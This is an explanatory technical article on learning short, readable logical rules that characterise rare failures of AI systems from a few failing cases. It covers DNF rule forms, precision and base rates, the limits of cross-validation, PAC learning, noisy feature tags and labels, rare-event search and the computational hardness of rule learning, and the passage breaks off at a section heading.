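# Learning Short, Readable Rules for Rare AI Failures from a Few Failing Cases

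## Few failures, many passes and a short rule

Learning a failure rule means finding a short logical condition that separates the inputs on which a system fails from the inputs on which it works. The learner starts with a handful of failing cases, many passing cases, and a list of yes/no properties, or features, for each input. The resulting rule is one a person can read, such as "the system fails when the prompt contains a date and a time zone". The methods come partly from computational learning theory, which studies what a program can infer from examples and how much data and computation it needs, and partly from hardware testing, where engineers often have very few failures to work from. Most of the difficulty comes from having so few failures. If there are only three, a great many rules will fit them, and no failures are left over for checking the rule.

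In an invented example, a language model reads emails and writes calendar entries. It enters the wrong day for 3 emails and the right day for 1,000 others. An engineer has described every email by 100 yes/no features, such as whether it contains a date, names a time zone, quotes an earlier message, or opens with a greeting. She wants to know what the 3 failing emails share that the other 1,000 lack.

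The engineer can't identify the condition for failure from the three failing emails alone. If each feature were an independent coin flip, three emails would agree on any given feature with probability 1/4 (1/8 for all yes, 1/8 for all no), so they would agree on about 25 of the 100 features by luck. The engineer needs the passing emails to rule out most of these shared features. If 400 passing emails also contain a date, a date on its own can't be the condition for failure. A combination, such as a date with a time zone, may remain a candidate if many passing emails have one or the other but none has both.

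### The form of the rule

A literal is a feature or its negation. "Names a time zone" and "does not name a time zone" are both literals, so 100 features give 200 of them. Literals joined by "and" make a term, also known as a conjunction or monomial. Terms joined by "or" make a formula in disjunctive normal form, or DNF. One candidate rule for the calendar example is

(date AND time zone) OR (quoted message AND NOT greeting)

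The rule has two terms and four literals, and it fires on an email if at least one term is true of that email.

There are two ways to limit the size of such a formula, and their names are easy to mix up. *Tight Bounds on Proper Equivalence Query Learning of DNF* (2011) defines a k-term DNF as having at most k terms, each of any length, and a k-DNF as having any number of terms, each with at most k literals. The rule above is both a 2-term DNF and a 2-DNF. A single term of five literals is a 1-term DNF and a 5-DNF, while five single features joined by "or" are a 5-term DNF and a 1-DNF. The definitions also allow a constant formula that never fires, which turns out to be a troublesome alternative to a learned rule.

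One reason to use this form is that humans appear to like using it, as Valiant observed in *Learning Disjunction of Conjunctions*. It also matches a plausible account of how failures arise. Hsieh and Wang (2018), in *A Concept Learning Tool Based On Calculating Version Space Cardinality*, reason that a single cause is usually a combination of feature values, which is a term, and that several causes are then several terms joined by "or". They expect the number of causes to be small, about 2 to 4, but this is an assumption that three failures cannot confirm.

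A rule that is easy to read can still be hard to find. According to *Faster exact learning of k-term DNFs with membership and equivalence queries* (2025), learning an arbitrary k-term DNF is very challenging even for fairly small k. The running time of the earliest method grows roughly as n to the power k for n features, so with 100 features it takes on the order of 10,000 steps for two terms and 100 million for four.

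### Scoring a rule

Suppose the engineer tries a rule that fires on 2 of the 3 failing emails and on 8 of the 1,000 passing ones. She needs four numbers:

- The base rate is the share of all inputs on which the system fails. In her collection it is 3 / 1,003 = 0.3%.
- Precision is the share of inputs satisfying the rule on which the system fails: 2 / (2 + 8) = 20%.
- Recall is the share of the system's failures that the rule covers: 2 / 3 = 67%.
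- The false-alarm rate is the share of passing inputs on which the rule fires: 8 / 1,000 = 0.8%.

Overall accuracy, the share of all cases a rule gets right, is useless for choosing a rule here. The engineer's rule is right on 2 failing and 992 passing emails, which makes 994 of 1,003, or 99.1%. A rule that never fires is right on all 1,000 passing emails and scores 99.7%. Choosing by accuracy would therefore favor a rule that finds none of the three failures over one that finds two. *Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) gives a smaller example of the same problem, in which a model can score 94.4% on a test set of 18 cases while its recall depends on the only positive case.

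Precision needs more care than recall or the false-alarm rate because it changes with the base rate. Baygin and colleagues hold a classifier fixed at 68% recall and a 4% false-alarm rate. With 100 positives and 100 negatives, 68 of its 72 alarms are correct, a precision of 94.4%. With 100 positives and 1,900 negatives, 68 of its 144 alarms are correct, a precision of 47.2%. At a base rate of 0.3%, the same classifier would have a precision of about 5%.

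This matters for the calendar example because the ratio of 3 failures to 1,000 passes may not reflect live traffic. Perhaps the engineer kept every failure that users reported in a month but sampled only 1,000 of that month's 100,000 passing emails. The real base rate would then be about 0.003%. With the same recall and false-alarm rate, her rule would fire on roughly 800 passing emails to catch 2 failures, so its precision would be about 0.25% instead of the 20% she computed.

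### Why cross-validation breaks down

People usually use held-out validation to check whether a rule holds beyond the cases it came from. They set aside some labelled cases, learn a rule from the rest, and test it on the cases they set aside. When cases are scarce, they use cross-validation, splitting the data into k parts, or folds, and testing on each fold in turn a rule learned from the other folds.

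With 3 failures and ten folds, at least seven folds contain no failure, and recall in such a fold is zero divided by zero. Stratified splitting, which spreads each class as evenly as possible over the folds, normally prevents this, but Forman and Scholz note in *Apples-to-Apples in Cross-Validation Studies* that it can't when the folds outnumber the positives, which here means any split into more than three. Precision is also undefined in any fold where the rule never fires, and a good rule for a rare failure seldom fires. Software tends either to fill in a zero or to skip the fold. Forman and Scholz show that zeros bias the score downwards and skipping biases it upwards. In one of their examples, with 16 positives over four folds, a text classifier flagged nothing in one fold. Its F-measure (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) ranged from 67% to 91% for the same predictions, depending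 on the averaging method and the treatment of that fold.

Three folds with one failure each avoid the undefined recall but otherwise don't help much. Recall over the three folds can only be 0, 33, 67 or 100%, and a procedure that catches new failures half the time would still catch all three with probability 1/8, if the folds are treated as independent. The engineer would also be testing three rules, each learned from two failures, and none of them is necessarily the rule she gets from all three. The problem is worse if the failures have separate causes. If two come from time zones and the third from a quoted message, holding out the third leaves no example of the quoted-message cause in the training data. The learner can then catch that email only by luck, however good the rule from all three would have been. Stratifying or repeating the splits can reduce or expose the instability, as Baygin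 and colleagues point out, but neither produces more positive cases.

Leave-one-out cross-validation, in which every case is its own fold, keeps the most data for learning and is a common choice for small datasets. But Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024) show in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* that holding out a case shifts the class balance of the remaining data away from that case's class. In the calendar example, the learner sees 2 failures among 1,002 emails when the held-out email is a failure, and 3 among 1,002 when it is a pass. The failure rate in the training data is therefore a third lower when the held-out email is a failure, so models that lean towards the average of their training data will score held-out failures too low.

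The effect can be large. Austin and colleagues ran logistic regression on random data and measured the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen positive gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative. A fair test of random data gives 0.5, but leave-one-out gave an average of 0.23. When they held out several cases at a time, the distortion was worse for more lopsided classes, and stratifying removed it only where every fold could have exactly the same mix of classes. They correct the bias by dropping one random training case in each round, from the class opposite to the held-out case, which keeps the training mix constant. With this method, the engineer must drop a failing email whenever she tests on a passing one, so all 1,003 rounds learn from only two failures. A learner that accepts only rules fitting every training case exactly doesn't base its predictions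 on the class average, so it probably suffers less from this bias, but it still has only two failures to learn from whenever the third is the test case.

Hsieh and Wang judged that cross-validation would not work for this kind of data and instead counted how many rules of a given size fit all the cases.

### Probably approximately correct

When no failures can be spared for checking a rule, learning theory's standard criterion for trusting it is probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which goes back to Valiant's *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984). The criterion requires that, with high probability over the sample, the learned rule errs rarely on new inputs from the same source. "Probably" allows for an unlucky sample, such as three very unusual emails. "Approximately" allows the rule some mistakes even when the sample is representative. Formally, for chosen small values ε and δ, the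 probability that the rule's error is at most ε must be at least 1 − δ.

Valiant settled for this weaker standard because, as he noted, even a large set of positive examples can't be relied on to determine a single term. If every failing email the engineer sees arrived on a weekday, she can't tell whether "weekday" belongs in the condition. But if weekend failures are so rare that she never sees one, a rule that wrongly includes "weekday" will seldom miss a failure. She may therefore be able to learn a rule that is rarely wrong, even though she can't identify the exact one.

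Valiant's original definition treats false alarms and misses separately, which matters when failures are rare. It requires that, with probability at least 1 − 1/h, the learned rule never fires where the true condition is false and misses at most a fraction 1/h of the positive examples, where h is a number the user sets. Misses are therefore measured as a share of the failures. If we count errors over all inputs instead, a rule that never fires has an error of 0.3% in the calendar example and satisfies any guarantee with ε at 1%. A PAC guarantee about rare failures therefore means little unless ε is well below the base rate or the guarantee treats misses separately.

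Estimating how many failures are needed requires an assumption about how varied they are, which Valiant illustrates with an urn of marbles. If every marble is of its own type, a small sample reveals little about the rest. If there are only S types, then with probability at least 1 − 1/h, 2h(S + ln h) draws will include types that make up all but a fraction 1/h of the urn. If the marbles are failures and the types are their causes, the formula gives 86 failing cases for two causes and h = 10. This is a generous upper bound. The exact requirement is 38, which is still far more than 3. Some bounds on a rule's errors don't require setting cases aside for validation, but they depend on assumptions about which rules the learner could have returned.

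The phrase "from the same source" also matters, because the theory assumes independent draws and failures often arrive in clumps. For clustered data, Baygin and colleagues estimate that N cases in clusters of average size m, with correlation ρ inside a cluster, are equivalent to about N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. If the three failing emails all came from one thread and ρ were 0.6, the engineer would have the equivalent of about 1.4 independent failures.

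### What the rule is for

Hsieh and Wang posed the problem in this form for chip verification, the work of checking that a chip behaves as its specification requires. Engineers apply input stimuli to a simulated design and record traces. A few traces, the positives, show some property of interest, and the engineers want to know which characteristics of the stimuli led to it. Every further sample requires a simulation run or a measurement on silicon, and it is hard to produce more positives without already knowing the cause. Some of their experiments used 100 features, two or three positives and 800 to 1,000 negatives, which is about the size of the calendar example. Missed failures are expensive. According to figures in *VCDiag* (2025), only 14% of chip projects avoid a respin (another round of design and manufacture) due to functional failures, and verification engineers spend 47% of their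 time debugging.

Hsieh and Wang wanted to name the true condition, the actual cause of the failures. But a rule can predict new failures without naming their cause. Suppose the calendar assistant fails on time zones, and every email in the company that names a time zone also contains a video-call link. A rule about links then predicts failures exactly as well as a rule about time zones, until someone names a time zone in an email without a link. An engineer who only wants to route risky emails to a human can use either rule, but removing the links won't fix the bug. Conversely, "date and time zone" may be a genuine cause and still predict poorly, because half of the failures come from quoted messages.

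A rule that only gives a person a lead to investigate doesn't have to be as reliable as a rule for either of those uses. In *Accelerating System-Level Debug Using Rule Learning and Subgroup Discovery Techniques*, Khasidashvili (2022) applied rule learning to the logs of many tests at Intel to give engineers "debug hints" about failures of a power-management feature. A hint can be quite wrong as a general statement and still be useful. The engineer's rule with 20% precision narrows 1,003 emails to ten worth reading side by side, and she may spot the bug in an afternoon. But somebody has to follow up each lead, and one that turns out to be a coincidence takes as long to investigate as one that points to a cause.

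The right check depends on how the engineer uses the rule. To test whether time zones are the cause, she can delete only the time zone from a failing email and run the assistant again. To test how well the rule predicts failures, she needs fresh emails from ordinary traffic, with enough failures among them to measure recall. A rule used only as a lead is useful if it helps her find the bug, even if the rule turns out to be false.

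## Describing the inputs and labelling the failures

A learned rule can only mention features on the engineer's list. If the calendar assistant fails on emails that name a time zone, and none of her 100 features records whether an email names one, no search over those features will find the real condition. She also needs a correct pass or fail label for every email. Features and labels both cost money and contain errors, and with only three failures, a single error can make the search miss the right rule.

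### Where features come from

Simulator settings are the most reliable source of features. When engineers test a driving agent in simulation, the program that generates the road has the road's exact shape, so getting the features takes no work beyond the run and introduces no tagging errors. But the settings don't cover everything that affects the outcome. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) separates the starting conditions, which a tester can set, from the remaining randomness in the agent and its environment, which the tester can neither see nor control. Rules written in terms of the settings can't include that randomness.

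Metadata, such as an email's sender, length and time of arrival, takes nearly as little effort to collect because the system already logs it. How often it is wrong depends on the logging, so the engineer has to check her own logs.

Many settings and metadata fields are numbers, which engineers usually turn into yes/no features by choosing a cutoff, such as "longer than 200 words". If all 1,003 emails have different lengths, there are 1,002 places to put the cutoff. An engineer who chooses one after seeing the failing emails has searched all 1,002 but added only one feature to her list. If she uses the quartiles as cutoffs before seeing the failures, she adds three features, and her list includes every cutoff she considered.

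People can tag properties that logs don't record, such as whether an email is sarcastic. But expert tags are expensive, and people make more mistakes on subtle properties than one might expect. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), 73 people judged whether "they" was singular or plural in 174 Reddit passages. The better half averaged 78.5% accuracy, a majority vote reached 86.2%, and the best individual reached 95.7%. The best language model, Kimi K3, scored 94.5%.

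An engineer can label features cheaply by writing one yes-or-no question for each, such as "Does this email name a time zone?", and having a language model answer it for every input. In *LLMs for automatic annotation of Mandarin narrative transcripts* (2026), having a model tag first and a person check afterwards cut annotation time by about 65%, and the model's fees were negligible. The best model's agreement with human annotators was 0.794, compared with 0.872 between humans.

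Even at 94.5% accuracy, tagging errors can easily make the true rule look wrong. Suppose the true condition is "date AND time zone" and a model gets each tag right 94.5% of the time, independently. The chance that all six relevant tags on the three failing emails are right is 0.945⁶, or 71%. Otherwise, at least one failing email appears to lack a date or a time zone, and the true rule no longer covers every failure. The passing emails are a bigger problem because there are more of them. If 400 contain a date but no time zone, and the model independently has a 1% chance of wrongly finding a time zone in each, there is a 98% chance that at least one passing email appears to satisfy the true rule. The engineer should therefore tag with ordinary code where she can, such as a pattern match for time-zone names, and check by hand the tags that a promising rule depends on.

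Tagging errors also don't behave like random noise. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) collected 13 million tags from 18 models on 37 social-science tasks and tested whether the tags led to the same statistical conclusions as human labels. Even the best models, including GPT-4o, led to wrong conclusions for about 31% of hypotheses. On one task, the risk of a wrong conclusion was 50% even though the tags had an F-measure of 93%. For several models and tasks, their errors did more damage than random errors at the same F-measure.

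For images, a vision-language model can answer the same kind of question or score how well a phrase matches a picture. In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) compared the tags from three such models with reference labels. Grounding DINO, an object detector that takes text descriptions, had 97% precision and 90% recall on the parts and colors of birds, but only 56% and 54% on features of celebrity faces. On synthetic pictures of simple shapes, the chat model LLaVA had 13% for both. Newer models may well do better, but an engineer can't assume that good results on one kind of image carry over to another.

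Deciding from a score whether an image contains a concept requires a threshold, and sometimes no threshold works well. Some methods of concept-based slice discovery, which look for groups of images that a vision system gets wrong, start from the scores of CLIP, a widely used model that rates the similarity between an image and a phrase. Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models*, examined these scores for bird species that normally show a certain body part. The average score for the part was 15.58 when it was visible and 15.61 when it wasn't, compared with 12.73 for species not associated with the part. Across three datasets, images without the concept had a higher average score than images with it in 40 to 50% of comparisons.

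Features can also come from a model's internal activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that re-expresses those activations through a large number of units, only a few of which are active at once. Many units respond to a recognizable concept. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, feed a text to a "reader" model, which doesn't have to be the model that failed. They take each unit's highest activation anywhere in the text and convert it to a yes or a no. Their autoencoder has 65,536 units, and one reading tags a text for all of them. Finding differences between sets of texts cost two to eight times as much with language models alone as with this method. A language model names each unit from ten phrases that activate it and ten that don't, so the name is a guess.

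The simplest threshold is zero, and *SynthSAEBench* (2026) counts any activation above it as a yes. A higher threshold may work better. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (Goldberg, Stein and colleagues, 2025) studied concept vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to concepts. Within a passage labelled as joyful, many words scored no higher for joy than words outside it, but a few scored far higher. Using only those extreme scores to detect concepts gave an F-measure of 0.83 on everyday photographs and 0.45 on texts labelled for emotion, compared with 0.67 and 0.28 when averaging over all the image patches or words.

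Autoencoder units can also fail to fire on some of the inputs they should detect. *SAEBench* (2025) describes a unit for words starting with S that might fire on 95% of them and miss an arbitrary 5%, because a more specific unit fires on those words instead. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) reports a unit for the letter S with a recall of 0.77 and a precision of 0.76. If a feature in the true rule had that recall, it would fire on all three failing emails with probability 0.77³, or 46%.

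### When the cause is missing from the list

Suppose the engineer has no feature for time zones, and every email with a time zone also has a video-call link, as in the earlier example. The search will return "date AND link", which fits all the data, and the engineer can't tell from the data that the link is substituting for the time zone. If a few passing emails contain a date and a link but no time zone, that rule no longer fits, and the search returns either a longer combination that fits by luck or nothing.

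A feature can also be a stand-in for something other than the property it is named after. In the bird experiment, a "wing visible" feature derived from CLIP scores would mostly record the species, so a rule using it would appear to be about wings but would actually be about species.

If a failing email and a passing email have the same answers to all 100 questions, no formula over those features can separate them, however long it is. Either a feature is missing, a tag or label is wrong, or the assistant behaves differently from run to run. Reading the two emails side by side is a good way to find out which. If there is no such pair, the engineer can always write a formula that fits by using one term of 100 literals for each failing email, but that formula is too long to count as a short rule.

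She should check the tags before concluding that a feature is missing or that a model can't detect it. In *Hide and Seek* (2026), SigLIP, another model that matches images with text, appeared unable to express a concept, but the fault was in the dataset's concept labels.

Autoencoders help here because they supply features that nobody thought to list. Jiang and colleagues examined 10,000 training examples for Tulu 3, an open language model, and found that autoencoder units for mathematics, lists and mathematical typesetting in the prompt co-occurred with a unit for "hope" in the response. The trained model had learned to write "I hope it is correct" when a problem had several parts and involved a character. An engineer writing features by hand would probably not have included "involves a character", and a language model that searched the same data did not find the pattern.

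But a longer list of features produces more terms that fit the failures by chance. With 100 features there are 19,800 possible terms of two literals, and with 65,536 there are about 8.6 billion.

### Adding features after reading the failures

Suppose the engineer reads the three failing emails, notices that each mentions a Thursday, and adds "mentions a Thursday" to her list. The list grows from 100 features to 101, and the number of two-literal terms from 19,800 to 20,200. But if the emails had all mentioned a restaurant, she would have added that instead. If there were 2,000 properties she might have noticed, she has effectively searched 2,100 features, which give 8.8 million two-literal terms, and a fit that would be surprising among 20,200 terms may be ordinary among that many.

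She can't correct for this exactly, because she can't list the properties she would have noticed. The safe course is to write the list of features before reading the failures. She can still use a feature she thinks of later, but she needs to test it on failures she hasn't seen.

Rewording the question for a language model has the same effect. Baumann and colleagues found that for 94.4% of the hypotheses where human labels showed no significant effect, at least one of the combinations of model and prompt they tried did show one. With only the seven best models, the figure was still 69.7%. They recommend fixing the model and prompt in advance and reporting every combination tried. An engineer who rewords her time-zone question until the answers match the failures has searched many features, even if she gives them all the same name.

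### Collecting the failing cases

Reports from users cost almost nothing and come from real traffic, but they only include failures that somebody noticed. Random testing avoids that bias but is slow. Uesato and colleagues point out that a tester needs at least 1/ε runs to be confident that a failure rate is below ε. If the calendar assistant's real failure rate is 0.003%, the engineer has to check about 33,000 emails, on average, for each failure she finds.

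Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind studied this problem in 2018. One of their agents had to keep a simulated humanoid standing. After 300,000 training episodes, each a complete run from a starting pose, it still fell about once in 110,000 episodes. A tester who started it from random poses would need more than 300,000 episodes to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall.

They wanted to train a network to predict the risk of failure from the starting pose, but the finished agent almost never fell, so they trained the network on records of earlier, weaker versions that fell much more often. To find a failure, they drew a batch of random poses, ran the finished agent from the pose with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until it fell. In the median case this took 33 episodes instead of about 110,000, roughly 3,100 times fewer. For a simulated driving agent, where a failure meant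 hitting a wall, it took 5 episodes instead of 1,000, with a median reduction of 198-fold.

The predictor only has to rank the poses correctly, so it doesn't matter much if it overestimates how often the finished agent falls. But the method assumes that weak and strong versions fail in related ways, so the predictor doesn't help find kinds of failure that appear only in the finished agent. The simpler method of rerunning the poses that caused falls during training needed a median of about 10,000 episodes to find a failure, but for one agent those poses produced no failures.

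Later work applies related ideas to language models. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, alter a model's activations to make harmful answers more common. They sample answers from the altered model and weight each one by how much more or less likely the original model was to produce it. Their method uses 10 to 20 times fewer samples than brute-force sampling and gives matching estimates. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) also uses weighted samples to estimate how often a model fails on a fixed prompt. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), which searches a model's activations for rare events, cautions that finding one failure isn't the same as estimating its probability.

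That caution matters for learning rules, because a search returns the failures that are easiest to find. Uesato and colleagues show that with a perfect predictor, the fastest search would run the riskiest input over and over. Three failures from a search may therefore be three copies of one failure. The engineer also needs passing emails from the same search. If the search returns mostly long threads and she compares its failures with passing emails from ordinary traffic, "long thread" will separate the two groups whether or not long threads cause the failures.

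The engineer can recover ordinary frequencies by weighting the cases if she knows how likely the search was to try each input. To estimate failure rates, Uesato and colleagues kept each random starting condition with a probability that rose with its predicted risk, then weighted each failure in inverse proportion to that probability. A failure from a condition they kept 1% of the time counts 50 times as much as one from a condition they kept half the time. For the humanoid, 15,000 episodes were enough to estimate the failure rate within a factor of three 95% of the time, compared with 510,000 for random testing. The engineer could use the same weights to estimate a rule's precision and recall in ordinary traffic, but weighting can't account for a kind of failure that the search never found.

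### One wrong label

Suppose again that the true rule is "date AND time zone", and that a fourth email also contained both and got the wrong day. Its recipient never complained, so the engineer counted it among her 1,000 passes. The version space is the set of rules in the class she is searching that fire on every failing case and on no passing case. The true rule fires on the fourth email, so this one wrong label removes the true rule from the version space.

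Other rules fit the labels instead. Adding any literal that is true of the three failing emails and false of the fourth produces such a rule. For example, if only the fourth opens with a greeting, "date AND time zone AND NOT greeting" fits perfectly. If the other 98 features behave like coin flips, about 12 of them will provide a suitable literal. The engineer then has about a dozen rules that agree with all 1,003 labels, and each will miss about half of future failures. Collecting more emails won't make the true rule fit while the wrong label remains.

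Mislabelling a pass as a failure does the same damage, because the true rule doesn't match it. But she can reread three failures in a few minutes, while rereading 1,000 passes takes days.

Automatic labelling is faster but makes too many mistakes to be used unchecked. In *Knowing Before Saying* (2025), GPT-4o mini's judgments of whether mathematics answers were correct matched human judgments in 90.9 to 94.8% of cases, depending on the dataset. A 5% error rate on the calendar labels would produce about 50 wrong labels, when there are only three real failures. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) tested a panel of language models on 500 translated passages, chosen to include many difficult ones. The panel caught 97.4% of the errors that the human author had marked, but only 64.5% of the passages it flagged were errors by the author's standard.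 Such a panel is useful as a first filter if a person then checks every flag, though judges who agree that a model failed may still disagree about why.

It takes less work to look for rules that disagree with only a few labels and then recheck those labels. "Date AND time zone" covers all three failures and matches only one email labelled a pass, so the engineer rereads that email and finds the wrong day. She should do this for several competing rules, because correcting only the labels that contradict her favorite would bias the data towards that rule. Noise-tolerant search allows for wrong labels within the algorithm itself.

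### When the same input sometimes passes

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same email can pass on one run and fail on the next. Angell and colleagues gave five models 313 harmful requests, running each request once with the randomness switched off and 10,000 times with it on. Olmo-3-7B answered 0.3% of the requests harmfully in the single run, but 17.9% at least once in the 10,000. For Llama-3.1-8B the figures were 1.6% and 74.0%, so more than 70% of the requests would have counted as passes after one run and failures after 10,000.

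Discarding every rule that matches a passing input can remove the true rule, even if nobody makes a labelling mistake. Suppose the assistant gets the day wrong on 30% of runs whenever an email contains a date and a time zone. If ten such emails are run once each, about three will fail and seven will pass, and the seven passes will eliminate the true rule.

No number of repeats can show that an email never fails. The engineer has to decide what failure rate counts as failing and run each email often enough to rule that rate out. An email that fails at rate q passes n runs in a row with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. To bring that probability below 5%, she needs about 3/q runs:

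| Failure rate to rule out | Runs without a failure |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

These numbers are for one email. With 1,000 passing emails, she needs 94 runs of each, or 94,000 in total, to rule out a 10% failure rate while keeping the chance of even one such mistake below 5%. Repeating only the passing emails on which a promising rule fires takes far fewer runs.

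She should rerun the failing emails too. If one of them passes 20 more runs, its failure rate is probably below 14%, and it isn't good evidence about a condition that makes the assistant fail reliably. She could count an email as failing if it fails on at least half of its runs and as passing if it fails on fewer than 5%, and leave out the rest. The rule she learns then describes only frequent failures.

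Each repeat has to use exactly the same text. Angell and colleagues found that ordinary rewording, with no attempt to trick the model, can change a request's failure rate by several orders of magnitude. If the engineer's features record only what an email asks for, two wordings with very different failure rates will have identical features, and no rule based on those features can separate them.

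## Choosing the form of rule

Once the engineer has her features and labels, she has to decide what kind of rule to look for. A single term is easy to read and quick to find, but it can't describe an assistant that fails for two unrelated reasons. Looser forms can describe more kinds of failure, but they also allow more rules that fit three failures by chance, and some are much harder to search.

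### What each form can express

A k-term DNF suits a system with a few causes of failure, even complicated ones, and a k-DNF suits a system with many simple causes. A k-CNF formula joins any number of clauses with "and", and each clause joins at most k literals with "or". The 2-CNF formula (date OR weekday) AND (time zone OR city name) suits a failure that requires two ingredients, each of which can take more than one form.

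A decision list is a series of tests, and the first one an email meets determines the prediction. For example, a list might predict a pass if the email has no date; otherwise, a failure if it names a time zone; and otherwise, a pass. Decision lists are a natural way to write rules with exceptions. If each test can be a term of up to k literals, the list is a k-decision list. According to *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025), k-decision lists can express everything that k-DNF and k-CNF formulas can, and more. A simple greedy method finds a list that fits the labeled emails. It repeatedly picks a test whose matching emails all have the same label, adds that test to the list, and sets those emails aside.

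A decision tree also checks one condition at a time, but the next condition depends on the last result. Every path to a "fail" leaf is a term, so a tree is a DNF formula whose terms never overlap. Avoiding overlap can make the tree much bigger than the rule. For the earlier candidate, (date AND time zone) OR (quoted message AND NOT greeting), the tree has to check for the quoted message and the greeting when an email has no date, and repeat both checks when it has a date but no time zone. *Interpretable DNFs* (Cooper, Bousdira and Carbonnel, 2025) tested CART, a standard tree-building algorithm, on a rule of this shape, and CART needed a tree four conditions deep to reproduce the rule exactly.

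### How many rules each form contains

To count the terms of three literals over 100 features, choose three features, which the engineer can do in 161,700 ways, and then decide whether to negate each one, which multiplies the count by 8. The same calculation gives the other lengths:

| Literals in the term | Number of terms | Increase over the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | |
| 2 | 19,800 | 99 times |
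| 3 | 1,293,600 | 65 times |
| 4 | 62,739,600 | 49 times |
| 5 | 2,409,200,640 | 38 times |

Adding a term increases the number of possible rules far more than adding a literal does. There are about 837 billion pairs of three-literal terms, roughly 650,000 times the number of single three-literal terms, and a third term multiplies the count by another 430,000. Splitting the same number of literals between terms also increases the count. There are 76 billion single terms with six literals, compared with 837 billion pairs of three-literal terms.

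Without a limit on length, there are 3¹⁰⁰ conjunctions, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, because each of the 100 features can appear plain, negated or not at all. There are about 10⁹⁵ two-term DNF formulas. For 2-DNF, each selection from the 4,950 pairs of un-negated features gives a different rule, so there are at least 2⁴⁹⁵⁰ rules, a number with 1,491 digits. The count for 2-CNF is the same, since negating a 2-DNF formula gives a 2-CNF formula. There are fewer shallow trees, with a bound from Cooper and colleagues giving at most 2.6 × 10¹⁶ trees three questions deep.

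A larger class of rules makes a lucky fit more likely, but it isn't necessarily harder to search. The engineer can find a conjunction that fits, if there is one, in a single pass through her emails. Finding a 2-CNF formula that fits takes little more effort, although there are vastly more 2-CNF formulas than conjunctions. The class of two-term DNF formulas is between these two in size, yet finding one that fits is NP-hard. No known method can always do it in time polynomial in the size of the data, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

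### The most specific conjunction

To find a conjunction that fits, the engineer lists every literal that all three failing emails share and joins them with "and". The result is the most specific conjunction that covers every failure, meaning the one that fires on the fewest inputs. Any other conjunction that covers the failures uses only some of these literals, so it fires wherever the most specific one does and possibly elsewhere. So if the most specific conjunction fires on a passing email, no conjunction fits the data.

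She doesn't need the passing emails to construct it. If the true condition is a conjunction, the most specific conjunction never raises a false alarm, because every literal of the true condition holds for all three failures and is therefore on her list.

The rule also keeps everything the failures share by accident. Suppose the true condition has five literals and the other 95 features are fair coin flips. Three failures will agree by chance on about a quarter of those 95 features, so the rule will contain about 24 accidental literals along with the five real ones. A new failure has only about a one in 17 million chance of matching all 24, so the rule is almost useless for predicting failures even though it includes every real cause.

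With five failures, only about 6 accidental literals would remain, and with eight, fewer than one on average. With only three, the engineer has to delete literals herself, and she needs the passing emails to know when to stop, because even a rule with no literals covers all three failures by firing on every email. If deleting a literal makes the rule fire on a passing email, she has gone too far. If she wants a rule with five literals, there are only 118,755 ways to choose them from the 29 shared ones, and a computer can check them all in seconds.

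### Sorting failures into terms

A two-term rule takes more work because the engineer doesn't know which failures belong together. Every failing email has to satisfy at least one term, so she must sort the failures into two piles, one per term. For each pile, she can form the most specific conjunction and check whether it fires on a passing email. If it does, no term can cover that pile without a false alarm, and she has to sort the failures differently.

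In *Computational Limitations on Learning from Examples* (1988), Pitt and Valiant proved that deciding whether any k-term DNF formula fits the data is NP-hard for every k ≥ 2. For k = 2, they started from a problem already known to be NP-hard, in which items must be split between two boxes so that no group on a given list ends up entirely in one box.

They turned the puzzle into a rule-learning problem with one feature and one failing case for each item. The failing case for item 7 has a "no" for feature 7 and a "yes" for every other feature. Each forbidden group becomes a passing case, with a "no" for every item in the group and a "yes" for the rest. If a pile contains several failing cases, the literals they share are the plain features of all the items outside the pile. Joining these literals with "and" gives a term that fires on a passing case exactly when that case's whole forbidden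 group is in the pile. A two-term formula therefore fits the data exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so a fast method for finding such formulas would also solve the puzzle.

This construction uses as many failing cases as features. With 100 failures, there are about 6 × 10²⁹ ways to sort them into at most two groups. With 20 there are 524,288 ways, and with three there are only four: all three together, or one apart from the other two. An engineer with only a few failures can try every grouping, so the hardness result doesn't prevent them from finding a two-term rule that fits.

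For someone with hundreds of failures, the theory is more discouraging. Assuming that fast randomized algorithms can't solve every problem in NP, Pitt and Valiant showed that even when a formula with k terms exists, for k of at least 4, no fast method can be sure of learning one with up to 2k − 3 terms. Under the same assumption, no fast method can reliably find a single term that covers half of the failing cases while firing on almost no passing ones. *Fast decision tree learning solves hard coding-theoretic problems* (2024) shows that even finding a small decision tree that is mildly correlated with the data is intractable in the worst case.

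These proofs rely on carefully constructed data, and Pitt and Valiant point out that theirs establish hardness only for particular distributions of examples. Ordinary data may be much easier to learn from. Aizenstein and Pitt (1995), in *On the Learnability of Disjunctive Normal Form Formulas*, observed that the formulas used in such proofs seem to be relatively rare, and gave a polynomial-time method that learns "most" DNF formulas under certain definitions of "most". They also built a formula that defeats a common greedy approach, which collects the terms of the hidden rule one at a time, so a method that usually works can still take exponential time on some problems. If an engineer can run the system on inputs she chooses, the time for learning a k-term DNF falls from roughly n to the power k to a polynomial in n and 2 to the power k, according to *Faster exact learning of k-term DNFs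 with membership and equivalence queries*.

### Finding the shortest rule

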